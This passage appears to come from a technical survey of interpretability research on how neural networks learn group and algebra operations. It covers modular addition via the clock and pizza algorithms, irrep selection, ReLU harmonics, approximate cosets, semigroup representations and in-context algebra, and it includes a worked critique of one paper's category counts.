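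These shares are only slightly above the chance level of 0.133, but an ordinary random start would almost never reach them. The embeddings contain 512 rows of 120 numbers, and averaging over that many rows reduces the standard deviation of the share to about 0.002. An initial share of 0.15 is about nine standard deviations above chance. The usual differences between seeds are therefore too small to overcome whatever favours the standard irrep.

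Jeong and colleagues do not know why training prefers the standard irrep to its rival. Wu and colleagues found that a complete circuit takes 25 neurons for the standard irrep and 100 for the rival, which suggests that training may favor the irrep that needs fewer neurons, but nobody has derived the preference from the training process. The preference is not absolute, since the rival appeared in some of the 50 networks that Chughtai and colleagues trained.

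In a cyclic group of prime order, many more representations are tied. In addition mod 97, each of the 48 nonzero frequencies is faithful and has a two-dimensional target subspace. The symmetries of the group map any of these frequencies to any other, so it is impossible to predict from the group alone which ones a particular network will use. The selection must depend on the initial weights and the choice of training examples.

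Levine poses the general question as an open problem. A network with one hidden layer of fixed width starts with random normal weights and is trained on a fixed group by gradient descent with weight decay. The irreps in its logits form a random subset of the group's irreps, and the problem is to find the probability of each subset as a function of the width and the strength of the weight decay. Levine is interested in selection for safety reasons, because networks with the same training loss can run different algorithms and so behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A theorem by Levine and colleagues gives the distribution for single neurons in certain commutative groups, without weight decay. There is still no formula for the probability that training selects standard × sign in a network of 128 neurons trained on $S_5$.

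## Different addition algorithms built on the same frequencies

Even a complete theory of which irreps training selects would not explain how a network computes with them. Addition is the clearest example because the irreps a network uses for it are just a list of frequencies. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes two algorithms that use the same frequencies and place every number on the same circles, but combine the two inputs differently.

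### Adding angles or averaging points

Both algorithms send the number $a$ to the point $(\cos wa, \sin wa)$ on a circle, where $w = 2\pi k/n$ for a modulus $n$ and a frequency $k$.

The clock algorithm adds the angles of the two points. It is GCR applied to a cyclic group, and Nanda and colleagues used it to explain their transformer for addition mod 113. Adding angles requires products such as $\cos wa \cos wb$, and the logit of a candidate $c$ is $\cos w(a+b-c)$.

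The pizza algorithm averages the two points instead. Their midpoint lies on the line through the centre at angle $w(a+b)/2$, at a distance of $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$ from the centre. The network then doubles the midpoint's angle to get $w(a+b)$. The logit is the clock's logit multiplied by the distance:

$$|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|\,\cos w(a+b-c).$$

For example, three unordered pairs of numbers add to 2 mod 5. The table shows these pairs at frequency 1, where each step is 72 degrees. The last two columns give the correct answer's lead over the best wrong answer.

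| Pair | Angles | Direction of midpoint | Distance from centre | Lead, clock | Lead, pizza |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 1 | 72°, 72° | 72° | 1 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 3 + 4 | 216°, 288° | 252° | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
| 0 + 2 | 0°, 144° | 72° | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

In the clock algorithm, each pair of angles adds up to 144 degrees, the position of 2, ignoring full turns. In the pizza algorithm, the three midpoints lie on one line through the centre, at either 72 or 252 degrees, and doubling either angle gives 144 degrees, again ignoring full turns. The lines for the different sums cut the disc into slices, which give the algorithm its name.

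The pizza algorithm works poorly for pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, even though their sums are 8 and 10. An odd modulus has no exact opposites, but for the worst pairs mod 59 the correct answer's lead shrinks to 2.7 per cent of its full size. A network can compensate by using other frequencies that place the same two numbers closer together.

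### Telling the two apart

Zhong and colleagues trained two versions of a one-layer transformer to add modulo 59. They fixed the attention layer in one version so that it always gave the two inputs equal weight, and left it trainable in the other. Two measurements distinguished the two versions.

Gradient symmetricity is the average cosine similarity between the gradients of a logit with respect to the embeddings of $a$ and $b$. If the network uses only the sum of the embeddings, as in the pizza algorithm, the two gradients are equal. In a product, the effect of changing one factor depends on the other, so the two gradients differ.

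Distance irrelevance is the spread of the correct answer's logit among input pairs with the same difference $a - b$, averaged over all differences and divided by the logit's spread over all pairs. In a pizza network with a few frequencies, the difference largely determines this logit, so the ratio is low.

| | Fixed attention | Trainable attention |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient symmetricity | 99.4% | 33.4% |
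| Distance irrelevance | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Accuracy with only three circles in the embeddings | 91.4% | 100% |

When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in the fixed-attention network, the pizza formula explained 99 per cent of the variance in its logits, compared with 75 per cent for the clock formula. Accuracy also dropped to zero at certain values of $a - b$, as the pizza formula predicts.

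"The Clock and the Pizza" also tests networks that mix fixed and trainable attention in varying proportions. Networks with mostly fixed attention scored as pizzas and those with mostly trainable attention scored as clocks, with a fairly sharp transition between them. Wider networks needed more trainable attention to score as clocks. Some networks near the transition may use the pizza algorithm at some frequencies and the clock algorithm at others.

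These comparisons cover only the networks whose embeddings formed clean circles. In the one-layer transformers, 34 per cent met Zhong and colleagues' strict criterion for this, as did about 10 per cent of the deeper ones. Other networks had embeddings that lay along lines or more complicated curves, and no one has worked out in detail how those networks add.

### How ReLUs double an angle

Zhong and colleagues checked that the hidden layer doubles the angle by running it on every input, which does not explain how it does so. *Modular addition without black-boxes* provides an explanation based on the neurons' phases. In the fixed-attention network, a neuron with phase $\varphi$ receives, up to a constant factor,

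$$\tfrac12\big(\cos(wa+\varphi) + \cos(wb+\varphi)\big) = \cos\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big).$$

Its output weights follow $\cos(wc + 2\varphi)$, with twice the input phase. The phases of the neurons that share a frequency are spread around the whole circle, so adding up their contributions approximates an integral over $\varphi$. Leaving out the factor that depends on $a-b$, which is the same for all these neurons, the integral is

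$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \mathrm{ReLU}\big[\cos\!\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\varphi\big)\big]\cos(wc+2\varphi)\,d\varphi = \tfrac23 \cos w(a+b-c).$$

To see why, let $\psi = w(a+b)/2 + \varphi$. The second cosine becomes $\cos(2\psi + w(c-a-b))$, which expands into a $\cos 2\psi$ term and a $\sin 2\psi$ term. The sine term integrates to zero because $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\psi)$ is symmetric about $\psi = 0$. The cosine term gives $\cos w(a+b-c)$ times the integral of $\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos\psi)\cos 2\psi$, which is 2/3. If the factor we left out is negative, the ReLU's input changes sign. This is the same as adding 180 degrees to $\varphi$, which changes $2\varphi$ by a full turn, so only the factor's absolute value matters.

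Each neuron acts as one rectangle under the curve, and a few rectangles are enough. With five neurons at phases 0, 72, 144, 216 and 288 degrees, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ all 0, the neuron at phase 0 contributes 1, those at 72 and 288 contribute $0.309 \times (-0.809) = -0.25$ each, and the other two are inactive. Multiplying the total, 0.5, by the width of a rectangle, $2\pi/5$, gives 0.628, while the exact integral is 0.667.

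Wu and colleagues used this change of variables for rho-sets, but with pairs of vectors instead of phases. A complete rho-set circuit would need far more neurons than these networks have, but the sum is smooth enough for a few well-spread neurons to approximate it.

In the main network that *Modular addition without black-boxes* examines, 512 neurons share four frequencies. Their phases are somewhat uneven, and the sums differ from the integrals by 3 to 5 per cent on average. Following the compact-proofs approach, the paper also computes an upper bound on this error, in time proportional to the number of weights, and gets 48 to 70 per cent. A bound under 100 per cent shows that the explanation captures something about the network, but this bound is more than ten times the true error because it assumes the steepest possible slope everywhere and ignores errors that cancel. Not every network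 fits the pattern. Of 151 networks, 100 had the same main frequency in the input and output weights of every neuron, and in those networks the error was below 10 per cent for 82 per cent of the frequencies.

### Frequencies that the ReLU adds

A cosine of frequency $k$ lies in a single irrep, but after a ReLU it no longer does:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\cos t) = \frac1\pi + \frac12\cos t + \frac{2}{3\pi}\cos 2t - \frac{2}{15\pi}\cos 4t + \cdots$$

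The new terms are harmonics, at multiples of the original frequency, and belong to other irreps. Mod 59, for example, a function of frequency 12 gains components at frequencies 24 and 48, and frequency 48 belongs to the same real irrep as frequency 11. The activations may therefore mix irreps even when the weights separate them cleanly.

The same expansion for a neuron with two inputs shows how much of its variance each term contributes. The shares below are for an ideal pizza neuron of frequency $k$ and a large modulus.

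| Part of the neuron's output | Share of variance | Phase |
|---|---|---|
| Frequency $k$ in $a$ alone | 37.2% | $\varphi$ |
| Frequency $k$ in $b$ alone | 37.2% | $\varphi$ |
| Frequency $k$ in $a+b$ | 10.9% | $2\varphi$ |
| Frequency $k$ in $a-b$ | 10.9% | 0 |
| Frequency $2k$ in $a$ or $b$ alone | 2.4% | $2\varphi$ |
| Everything else | 1.4% | various |

Only a ninth of the variance encodes the sum. Chughtai and colleagues measured almost the same share, 11.3 per cent, for the product term in the standard neurons of $S_5$, which GCR could not explain. A ReLU may simply produce a small product term from the sum of two matched inputs.

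The output weights have phase $2\varphi$, so summing over neurons with evenly spread phases cancels every part with a different phase. The harmonics at $2k$ survive along with the useful term, and they raise the logits of $c = 2a$ and $c = 2b$. At each frequency, these two unwanted peaks are a third as high as the correct one. They are also the main reason that pizza logits depend on $a-b$, because

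$$\cos w(a-b)\cos w(a+b-c) = \tfrac12\big(\cos w(2a-c) + \cos w(2b-c)\big).$$

Networks that square their hidden sums have the same two extra peaks.

In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network to add mod 23, then replaced the ReLU without retraining to test which part of it the network needs. The network still got every sum right with the absolute value, the square or the fourth power. With $x$ or $x^3$, accuracy dropped to about 4 per cent, chance level. Those two functions are odd, meaning they change sign with their input. Two neurons whose phases differ by 180 degrees receive opposite inputs but have the same output weights, so the odd parts of their outputs cancel.

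A harmonic in the weights can also correct one that the ReLU creates. *Modular addition without black-boxes* finds that the pizza formula explains 86 per cent of the variance in its main network's logits and the clock formula 98 per cent, although fixed attention should produce a pizza. Most neurons in these networks have a weaker second frequency at exactly $2k$, with phase $2\varphi + \pi$. This component passes through the linear half of the ReLU and lowers the logits of $2a$ and $2b$, where the unwanted peaks are. At the strength that best removes the peaks, the factor multiplying the correct logit varies between 0.42 and 0.72 instead of between 0 and 1. The pizza formula does explain 99 per cent of the contribution from the absolute-value half of the ReLU.

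Zhong and colleagues noticed that the circles in the embeddings come in pairs, with one frequency twice the other. They thought the second circle of each pair had little effect on the predictions by the end of training. But adding the three second circles raised their network's accuracy from 91.4 to 100 per cent, and the later analysis shows that these circles reshape the logits. A researcher would miss this correction by discarding the weaker frequencies as noise, and would wrongly conclude from the logits alone that the network uses the clock algorithm.

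Other networks have harmonics in their weights for a different reason. Swaroop (2026), in *Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking*, trained networks with one layer of 256 ReLUs to add mod 97 and found that most neurons' input weights follow square waves, which jump between two values, rather than cosines. An ideal square wave of frequency $k$ has about 81 per cent of its variance at $k$, 9 per cent at $3k$ and the rest at higher odd multiples. Such a neuron therefore looks slightly impure when projected onto the irreps, even though its weights are very regular. In networks that Swaroop built by hand, square-wave inputs gave higher accuracy than cosines with ReLUs (98.5 against 97.9 per cent at the width of the trained networks), but lower accuracy with squared activations. The small advantage with ReLUs suggests, but does not prove, a reason for the square waves.

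Swaroop also trained networks with 30 per cent of the training labels wrong, and they got only 0.4 per cent of unseen sums right. Swaroop then took each neuron's main frequency and phases and used them to rebuild the networks from ideal square waves and cosines of equal height. This raised accuracy to 95.8 per cent. The noisy networks had thus learned suitable frequencies and phases, although the wave shapes and the neurons' relative strengths came from the rebuilding.

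Training does not always lead a neuron to a single frequency. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) constructs a ReLU neuron that becomes inactive on every input during training and then stops changing, with its weights spread equally over all nonzero frequencies. Such a neuron contributes nothing to the output, so this counterexample limits what one can prove about training more than it limits explanations of working networks.

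### Approximate cosets and the number of frequencies

McCracken and colleagues argue that the clock and the pizza are two forms of one algorithm, an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. The classical theorem implies that a number $c$ that is 3 mod 7 and 10 mod 13 must be 10 mod 91. Each remainder restricts $c$ to a coset, and the two cosets share only one element mod 91.

A neuron can detect a coset if its frequency shares a factor with the modulus. Mod 66, the function $\cos(2\pi \cdot 11a/66)$ equals $\cos(2\pi a/6)$, so it depends only on $a$ mod 6. Mod 67, the same frequency gives 67 different points on the circle, and because 67 is prime there are no useful cosets to detect. But the neuron still responds almost equally to some numbers. Since $11 \times 6 = 66$ is one less than 67, adding 6 moves a number only one place around the circle, so 0, 6, 12, 55 and 61 all lie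 close together.

McCracken and colleagues call such a set an approximate coset. For a frequency $f$ with no factor in common with $n$, let $d$ be the number for which $fd$ leaves remainder 1 mod $n$. An approximate coset around $c$ is then a run of numbers in steps of $d$:

$$\{c - k_1 d,\ \dots,\ c - d,\ c,\ c + d,\ \dots,\ c + k_2 d\}.$$

For $f = 11$ and $n = 67$, $d$ is 61, or $-6$ modulo 67. If $f$ and $n$ share a factor, each place in the run holds a whole exact coset.

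In their algorithm, a network picks a few frequencies at random, uses neurons at each frequency to detect approximate cosets that contain the answer, and adds up the results. With $m$ frequencies of equal weight, the logit of $c$ is the sum of $m$ cosines, and the correct answer scores $m$. A wrong answer can come close only if it lies near the correct one on nearly all the circles. The chance of this falls exponentially with the number of frequencies, while the number of wrong answers grows only in proportion to $n$, so about $\log n$ frequencies are enough. McCracken and colleagues prove that with probability at least $\rho$, the correct answer leads every other by more than $\delta m$ if

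$$m > \frac{2\ln n - 2\ln(2 - 2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta) - 1}.$$

For $n = 113$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.1$, the numerator is $9.455 + 3.219 = 12.67$ and the denominator is $3.447 - 1 = 2.447$. Their ratio is about 5.2, so six random frequencies give the correct answer a lead of more than 0.6 out of 6 with at least 90 per cent probability. Doubling the modulus adds about 0.57 to the bound, and a modulus of a million would need 13 frequencies. Raising the margin to $\delta = 0.5$ increases the bound for $n = 113$ to 16. This many frequencies are sufficient but not necessary, since Nanda and colleagues' five frequencies come close to that larger margin.

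In experiments with widely varying moduli $n$, including primes and powers of 2, the number of learned frequencies grew roughly as the logarithm of $n$ for transformers with fixed or trainable attention and for networks without attention. Networks with one hidden layer and no trainable embedding learn every frequency instead, and McCracken and colleagues do not know why. Their theorem also doesn't determine how many neurons each frequency needs.

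The number of frequencies also determines the geometry of the learned weights. Neural collapse theory predicts that a classifier's classes end up equally far apart, which takes $n - 1$ dimensions for $n$ classes. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (2026) points out that networks for modular addition instead arrange their embeddings and output weights in two-dimensional circles, and that the output weights usually take this shape first. Each frequency contributes one circle, so a network with $m$ frequencies needs $2m$ dimensions. If a network with an odd modulus $n$ used all the frequencies equally, it would fill $n - 1$ dimensions and put the numbers equally far apart, as neural collapse predicts.

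McCracken and colleagues tested networks with one to four layers across many learning rates and weight penalties. In the first layer, a cosine in $a$ plus a cosine in $b$ fitted the input to almost every neuron, and the fit improved with width. In networks without attention, replacing the neurons in every layer with sums of such cosines usually left accuracy unchanged. Transformers needed an extra term in $a+b$ from the second layer on. For addition mod 66, all the designs favoured frequencies that give exact cosets.

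### One algorithm or several

Part of the approximate-coset account is true by definition. A ReLU keeps the positive part of a cosine, which covers one arc of the circle, and any arc is an approximate coset. McCracken and colleagues acknowledge that every sinusoidal neuron satisfies their theorem about where neurons fire. The evidence for approximate cosets is therefore the evidence that the neurons are sinusoidal, which is also an assumption of the clock and pizza accounts.

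The prediction about the number of frequencies could have failed, and it held up well. But the prediction follows from a sum of cosines, which is the clock's formula for the logits, so its success supports GCR equally well. The preference for exact cosets mod 66 is better evidence for the coset view, although the theorem does not predict it.

The comparison with the Chinese remainder theorem is also loose. Knowing a number's remainder mod 7 narrows 91 candidates to 13, but a cosine passed through a ReLU with no offset is positive for about half of all numbers. The output layer also adds graded scores instead of intersecting sets. The account correctly describes how the frequencies work together, but within each frequency it is only a coarser description of the clock and pizza algorithms. It does not explain how a ReLU turns two inputs into a function of their sum, or which pairs a network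 with one frequency will get wrong.

*On the geometry and topology of representations* makes a stronger case for unification by measuring the phases of individual neurons. Suppose a first-layer neuron receives $\cos(wa + \varphi_L) + \cos(wb + \varphi_R)$. If $\varphi_L = \varphi_R$ in every neuron, the inputs to neurons of the same frequency depend only on the sum of the two points on the circle, so they form a flat disc, as in the pizza algorithm. If the two phases vary independently across neurons, the inputs depend on both angles separately and form a torus (the surface of a doughnut) in four dimensions, so the network can handle opposite points without difficulty.

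The torus also gives a simple way to produce the clock's logits with neurons that add their two inputs before the ReLU instead of multiplying them. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that if $\varphi_L$ and $\varphi_R$ are random and independent and the output phase is their sum, a layer of ReLUs adds correctly modulo an odd prime with probability approaching 1 as the layer widens. In the proof, each neuron's contribution, averaged over the phases, is proportional to $\cos w(a+b-c)$ and doesn't depend on $a-b$, so the logits are those of a clock.

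To see which case occurs in practice, the geometry paper's team trained 703 networks of each of four designs to add mod 59. Two designs were Zhong and colleagues' transformers, one with fixed attention and one with trainable attention. Of the other two, which had no attention, one added the two embeddings before the hidden layer and the other passed them to it separately. Only this last design produced a torus. In both transformers, most neurons had nearly equal phases. The team also analysed the clock network that Zhong and colleagues had published. At one of its frequencies, two dimensions accounted for more than 99 per cent of the variance of the first-layer inputs, so it contained the same disc as the pizza.

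The team then counted the holes in the shapes that the activations form in networks with one to three layers. A disc has no holes, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and an enclosed space. The two transformers showed almost the same sequence, from a disc in the first layer to a circle or a disc later. The design with separate embeddings went directly from a torus to a circle. The paper concludes that all four designs compute the same map, from the torus of input pairs to the circle of sums, and that some flatten the torus into a disc on the way.

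This is good evidence that trainable attention does not usually produce the clock as Zhong and colleagues described it, but it does not show that the two transformers are equivalent. The theorem excludes the clock only by assuming that each first-layer neuron's input is a function of $a$ plus a function of $b$. In the networks with trainable attention, a few neurons also respond directly to $a + b$, so the attention layer performs some of the multiplication that the clock requires. Zhong and colleagues' measurements do not separate every pair of networks, but gradient symmetricity differs clearly between the two transformers. On the paper's measure of distance between distributions, the two transformers are 0.78 apart, while the two designs without attention, which lie at opposite extremes, are 1.35 apart.

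## Operations that are not groups

The clock and pizza algorithms combine frequencies in different ways, but both get those frequencies from the group of remainders under addition. A network can also learn operation tables in which elements lack inverses or the operation isn't associative. Maschke's theorem doesn't cover these tables, although some of them still split into irreps. When the operation is associative, the table splits this way exactly when its algebra is semisimple.

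A semigroup is a set with an associative operation, and a monoid is a semigroup with an identity element. Neither needs inverses, so a representation of a monoid may use matrices that are not invertible. The semigroup algebra consists of all weighted sums of elements, such as $2a - 3b$, multiplied out term by term. The Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Semi-group algebra* explains that describing the algebra's representations is equivalent to describing the semigroup's, so semisimplicity of the algebra again means that all the semigroup's representations are completely reducible.

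### One monoid that splits and one that does not

The monoid $\{1, e\}$ with $e^2 = e$ is logical AND, with 1 for true and $e$ for false. In any representation, the matrix $E$ of $e$ satisfies $E^2 = E$. Every vector $v$ is the sum of $Ev$, which $E$ leaves unchanged, and $v - Ev$, which $E$ sends to zero. The space therefore splits into lines on which $e$ acts as 1 and lines on which it acts as 0. These two actions are the monoid's irreps, and their squared dimensions sum to 2, the number of elements.

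The monoid $\{1, a, 0\}$ with $a^2 = 0$ behaves differently. It has a representation that sends 0 to the zero matrix and $a$ to

$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

This matrix sends $(x, y)$ to $(y, 0)$, so the line of vectors $(x, 0)$ is invariant. Any complement is a line spanned by some $(x, y)$ with $y \neq 0$, and $a$ sends that vector to $(y, 0)$, which is not on the line, so no complement is invariant. The averaging proof fails because it uses the inverse of every element, and $a$ has none. Dividing by the number of elements is still possible, since the entries are real numbers.

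This monoid also has only two irreps. One sends every element to 1, and the other sends 1 to 1 and both $a$ and 0 to 0. Their squared dimensions add up to 2, but the monoid has three elements. The missing function is 1 at $a$ and 0 elsewhere, which is the top right entry of the matrices above. Both irreps give $a$ and 0 the same value, so a network that stored elements only through irreps could not distinguish them and would get at most seven of the nine products right.

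The radical of an algebra is the part that all its irreps map to zero. *Projective indecomposable modules and quivers for monoid algebras* (2017) describes it as the smallest ideal that leaves a semisimple algebra when we set its elements to zero. An ideal is a subspace that multiplication by any element of the algebra maps into itself. For $\{1, a, 0\}$, the radical consists of the multiples of $a - 0$, where 0 is the monoid element rather than the number.

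Finite inverse semigroups include many non-groups, and their complex algebras have no radical. In an inverse semigroup, each $x$ has exactly one partner $y$ with $xyx = x$ and $yxy = y$. Each element of $\{1, e\}$ is its own partner, but in $\{1, a, 0\}$ the product $aya$ is 0 for every $y$, so $a$ has no partner. *Fourier inversion for finite inverse semigroups* (Malandro, 2012) builds Fourier transforms on Munn's theorem that these algebras are semisimple. One example is the rook monoid, which consists of the ways to place rooks on a chessboard so that none attacks another. On a 3-by-3 board there are 34 placements, and the irreps have dimensions 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 and 3, whose squares add up to 34. Three of these irreps come from $S_3$, the group formed by the six placements with three rooks.

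*Semigroups of rectangular matrices under a sandwich operation* (2015) credits a 1955 paper by Munn with reducing the representations of a finite semigroup to those of simpler pieces. Coleman recounts that if the algebra of a finite semigroup is semisimple, it is a direct sum of matrix algebras over group algebras. An analyst who finds a non-group semigroup with a semisimple algebra can therefore look for the groups inside the semigroup.

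Functions from different irreps of a group are perpendicular, but this can fail for other operations even in the semisimple case. For example, the irreps of $\{1, e\}$ give the functions $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 0)$, whose inner product is 1. The function $(0, 1)$ is the first minus the second, so its two parts have squared lengths 2 and 1, although its own squared length is 1. The shares of squared length used to measure concentration in a group's blocks therefore no longer add up to 100 per cent.

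### Multiplication with a zero

The remainders mod 113, including 0, form an inverse semigroup under multiplication. Its irreps over the complex numbers are the 112 irreps of the nonzero remainders, each extended by sending 0 to 0, and one more that sends every remainder to 1.

The shares are easy to fix here. Any function on the 113 remainders is a sum of three perpendicular parts: its value at 0, its mean over the nonzero remainders, and its variation around that mean. The variation splits into frequencies once we write the nonzero remainders as powers of a generator, as Nguyen did. This approach covers the 12,544 products without a zero factor. For the other 225, the network only has to detect a zero.

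### Operations that are not associative

Matrix multiplication is associative, so any representation gives $(ab)c$ and $a(bc)$ the same matrix. If these are different elements, the representation cannot be faithful. Subtraction mod 5 therefore has no faithful representation, since $(3 - 1) - 1 = 1$ but $3 - (1 - 1) = 3$. In general the two bracketings differ by $2c$, so for an odd modulus every representation of subtraction gives all the elements the same matrix.

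Subtraction is no harder for a network than addition. The embedding of the second input can store the angle of $-b$ instead of $b$, and the logits become $\cos w(a - b - c)$. Like subtraction, division mod 97, on which Power and colleagues demonstrated grokking, is non-associative but becomes a group operation after relabelling one input. Irreps are therefore useful whenever relabelling each input and the output separately turns the operation's table into that of a group.

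Other non-associative operations come from a group in a less direct way. Shutman and colleagues trained networks on words, which are expressions in $a$, $b$ and their inverses, such as $a^2b$ or $aba^{-1}$. For an irrep $\rho$,

$$\rho(a^2b) = \rho(a)\,\rho(a)\,\rho(b).$$

The entries of $\rho(a)\rho(a)$ are sums of products of two entries of $\rho(a)$, and such products generally contain several irreps, which the group's fusion rules list. In $S_3$, products of two entries of the two-dimensional irrep can contain all three irreps. For the word $a^2b$, an output in the two-dimensional irrep therefore combines a right input in the same irrep with a left input in any of the three. Of the 27 ways to choose irreps for the left input, right input and output, five occur for $a^2b$. Only three occur for the ordinary product $ab$, and each uses the same irrep throughout. A neuron with different irreps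 in its three functions may therefore be doing what is needed to compute $a^2b$.

To estimate how many neurons a word needs, Shutman and colleagues write its table as a three-dimensional array, with a 1 wherever $c$ is the correct answer for $a$ and $b$ and a 0 elsewhere. The tensor rank of this array is the smallest number of terms $l(a)\,r(b)\,u(c)$ that add up to it. Each multiplying unit in their main network contributes one term, so the rank is the smallest width that reproduces the array exactly. A width of $|G|^2$ is always enough, because the network can use a separate unit to memorise each pair of inputs. Grouping the irreps that the fusion rules allow gives tighter upper bounds.

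The table compares these bounds with the widths of trained networks. $D_8$ is the symmetry group of a regular octagon, $M_5(2)$ is a non-abelian group of 32 elements, and the long word is $aba^{-1}ba^2b^3ab^{-1}$.

| Word | Group | One unit per pair | Bound from fusion rules | Width of trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a^2b$ | $S_4$ | 576 | 342 | 64 |
| $a^2b$ | $D_8$ | 256 | 52 | 32 |
| $a^2b$ | $M_5(2)$ | 1,024 | 152 | 64 |
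| Long word | $S_4$ | 576 | 446 | 64 |
| Long word | $D_8$ | 256 | 40 | 32 |
| Long word | $M_5(2)$ | 1,024 | 48 | 64 |

All six networks trained on the whole table, got every answer right and reached a loss below $10^{-6}$. Most were narrower than the bound, so the bounds are far from tight. For $a^2b$ in $S_4$, this is because the square of a permutation is always even, so $a^2$ is one of the 12 elements of $A_4$, and multiplying $b$ by it preserves the parity of $b$. Multiplying in $A_4$ through its real irreps takes 31 products by the ordinary method (1 + 3 + 27). Doing this once for even $b$ and once for odd $b$ takes 62, which fits in 64 units.

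The predictions about which irreps occur together were more accurate. Shutman and colleagues projected the trained weights onto the group's blocks for nine combinations of word and group. In eight, the irreps in the left, right and output weights fell into one of the groupings they had computed to be the most economical. The exception was the long word in $S_4$, where grouping saves little.

Networks with ordinary activations also learned words from part of the table, though less reliably. Networks with 48 ReLU neurons, trained on 80 per cent of the table for $a^2b$ in $D_8$, reached a median accuracy of 92 per cent on unseen pairs over 20 runs, and the best run reached 100 per cent. Initial experiments showed a similar but noisier pattern in the weights of these networks.

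### Finite-dimensional algebras

Notsawo, Dumas and Rabusseau (2026), in *Grokking Finite-Dimensional Algebra*, moved further from groups. An algebra is a vector space with a product that distributes over addition, and the product need not be associative. If $a_1, \dots, a_n$ is a basis, the products of basis elements determine all the others:

$$a_i \cdot a_j = \sum_k C_{ijk}\, a_k.$$

The numbers $C_{ijk}$ form the structure tensor. A group fits this framework if we take its elements as the basis and set $C_{ijk}$ to 1 when $a_i a_j = a_k$ and to 0 otherwise.

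In the main experiments, the elements were pairs of remainders mod 7, which gives 49 elements and 2,401 products to learn. Eight remainders mod 7, called the structure tensor, define the multiplication, so there are $7^8$ = 5,764,801 possible tensors. Notsawo and colleagues sorted all of them by whether the multiplication is associative, whether it is commutative and whether it has a unit (an identity element).

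| Associative | Commutative | Unit | Tensors reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 996 |
| Yes | Yes | No | 1,741 |
| Yes | No | No | 96 |
| No | Yes | No | 114,912 |
| No | No | No | 5,647,056 |

They took ten tensors from each category and trained networks on between 20 and 90 per cent of each table, with two runs per setting. Networks learned fastest the algebras that were both commutative and associative but had no unit, followed by those that were only associative. Learning times for the other three categories were almost indistinguishable. The non-associative algebras have no faithful representation but took no longer to learn than the algebras with a unit, so faithful representations are evidently not what makes a table quick to learn.

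Notsawo and colleagues attribute the ranking to the number of available representations. A representation must map an identity element to the identity matrix, which rules out many otherwise valid choices of matrices, and they argue that this slows training.

The first two rows of the table cannot be right, although their sum, 2,737, is correct. Any of the 48 nonzero elements can be the unit. Once we have chosen it, the algebra depends only on the square of one element $x$ that is not a multiple of the unit, and this square can be any of the 49 elements. That makes 48 × 49 = 2,352 algebras with a unit, all of them commutative and associative, so only 385 of the 2,737 lack one. About 78 per cent of the tensors in the second row must therefore have a unit. If the researchers drew their ten examples at random from that row, about eight of them were in the wrong category.

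The 385 algebras that really lack a unit are easy because all their products lie on a single line, so there are at most seven possible answers. In the 96 algebras that are associative but not commutative, the product depends on one of its inputs only through a single remainder mod 7. The size of the effective table may therefore explain the ranking without reference to representations.

This reading agrees with the paper's other main finding, that the networks took longer to generalise and had a higher test loss when the structure tensor had a higher rank after flattening it into a matrix. For the flattening that the paper mainly uses, this rank is the dimension of the space spanned by the products. Multiplying by a unit produces every element, so an algebra with a unit always has the full rank of 2. The paper also concludes that tensors with many zeros are easier to learn, but the number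 of zeros, unlike the rank, depends on the choice of basis.

To look for algebraic structure inside the networks, the team fitted a probe that predicts the output layer's features for $ab$ from the features of $a$ as the left input and $b$ as the right input. The probe is linear in each input. Its fit was poor until the network began to generalise, then improved sharply. The fitted map need not be matrix multiplication, so the same probe would work for a non-associative product, but it does not show which algorithm the network runs.

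The probe's test case was multiplication of complex numbers mod 7, with $i^2 = 6$. No remainder mod 7 squares to 6, so every nonzero element has an inverse, and the 48 nonzero elements form a cyclic group. The multiplication table of $C_{48}$ therefore accounts for 2,304 of the 2,401 products, although the paper presents the operation as a step beyond groups. A Fourier transform over powers of a generator could test for key frequencies, as it does for multiplication mod 113.

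Some of the other algebras with a unit contain an element $x \neq 0$ with $x^2 = 0$. These algebras include a copy of $\{1, a, 0\}$, so their multiplication tables do not split into irreps. The paper's categories mix these 336 algebras with the semisimple ones, so the experiments do not show whether a radical makes a table harder to learn.

### Learning the operation from context

In all these networks, the embedding of a symbol can store a matrix or an angle because the symbol always stands for the same element. Todd, Brinkmann and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Algebra*, removed this possibility by training on 16 symbols whose meanings change at random from one sequence to the next. Each sequence lists 200 products from cyclic and dihedral groups with up to 10 elements. The embedding of a symbol is therefore not a function on any group, so it has no block shares to measure.

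A four-layer transformer learned the task using rules about symbols. One attention head, a component that moves information between positions, copies the answer from an earlier occurrence of the same product or, if only the reversed product appeared, from that. Copying from the reversed product works in cyclic groups, but in dihedral groups the answer the head promoted in this case was correct only 32.5 per cent of the time. Other parts of the network detect the identity element or eliminate candidates by cancellation, because if $xb = g$, then $xy$ cannot be $g$ for any other $y$. Todd and colleagues found a 16-dimensional subspace of activations that holds the set of candidates. Transplanting its contents from one sequence to another changed the answer as predicted 99.8 per cent of the time.

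They also tested structures absent from training, using products whose answers the network could not copy. A quasigroup is a table in which every element appears exactly once in each row and column, and a magma can be any table.

| Structure | Guaranteed properties | Accuracy on products it could not copy |
|---|---|---|
| New groups with 8 elements | Associativity, identity, inverses | Nearly perfect |
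| Semigroup | Associativity | Nearly perfect with enough examples |
| Quasigroup | Cancellation | At most 50% |
| Magma | None | Near zero |

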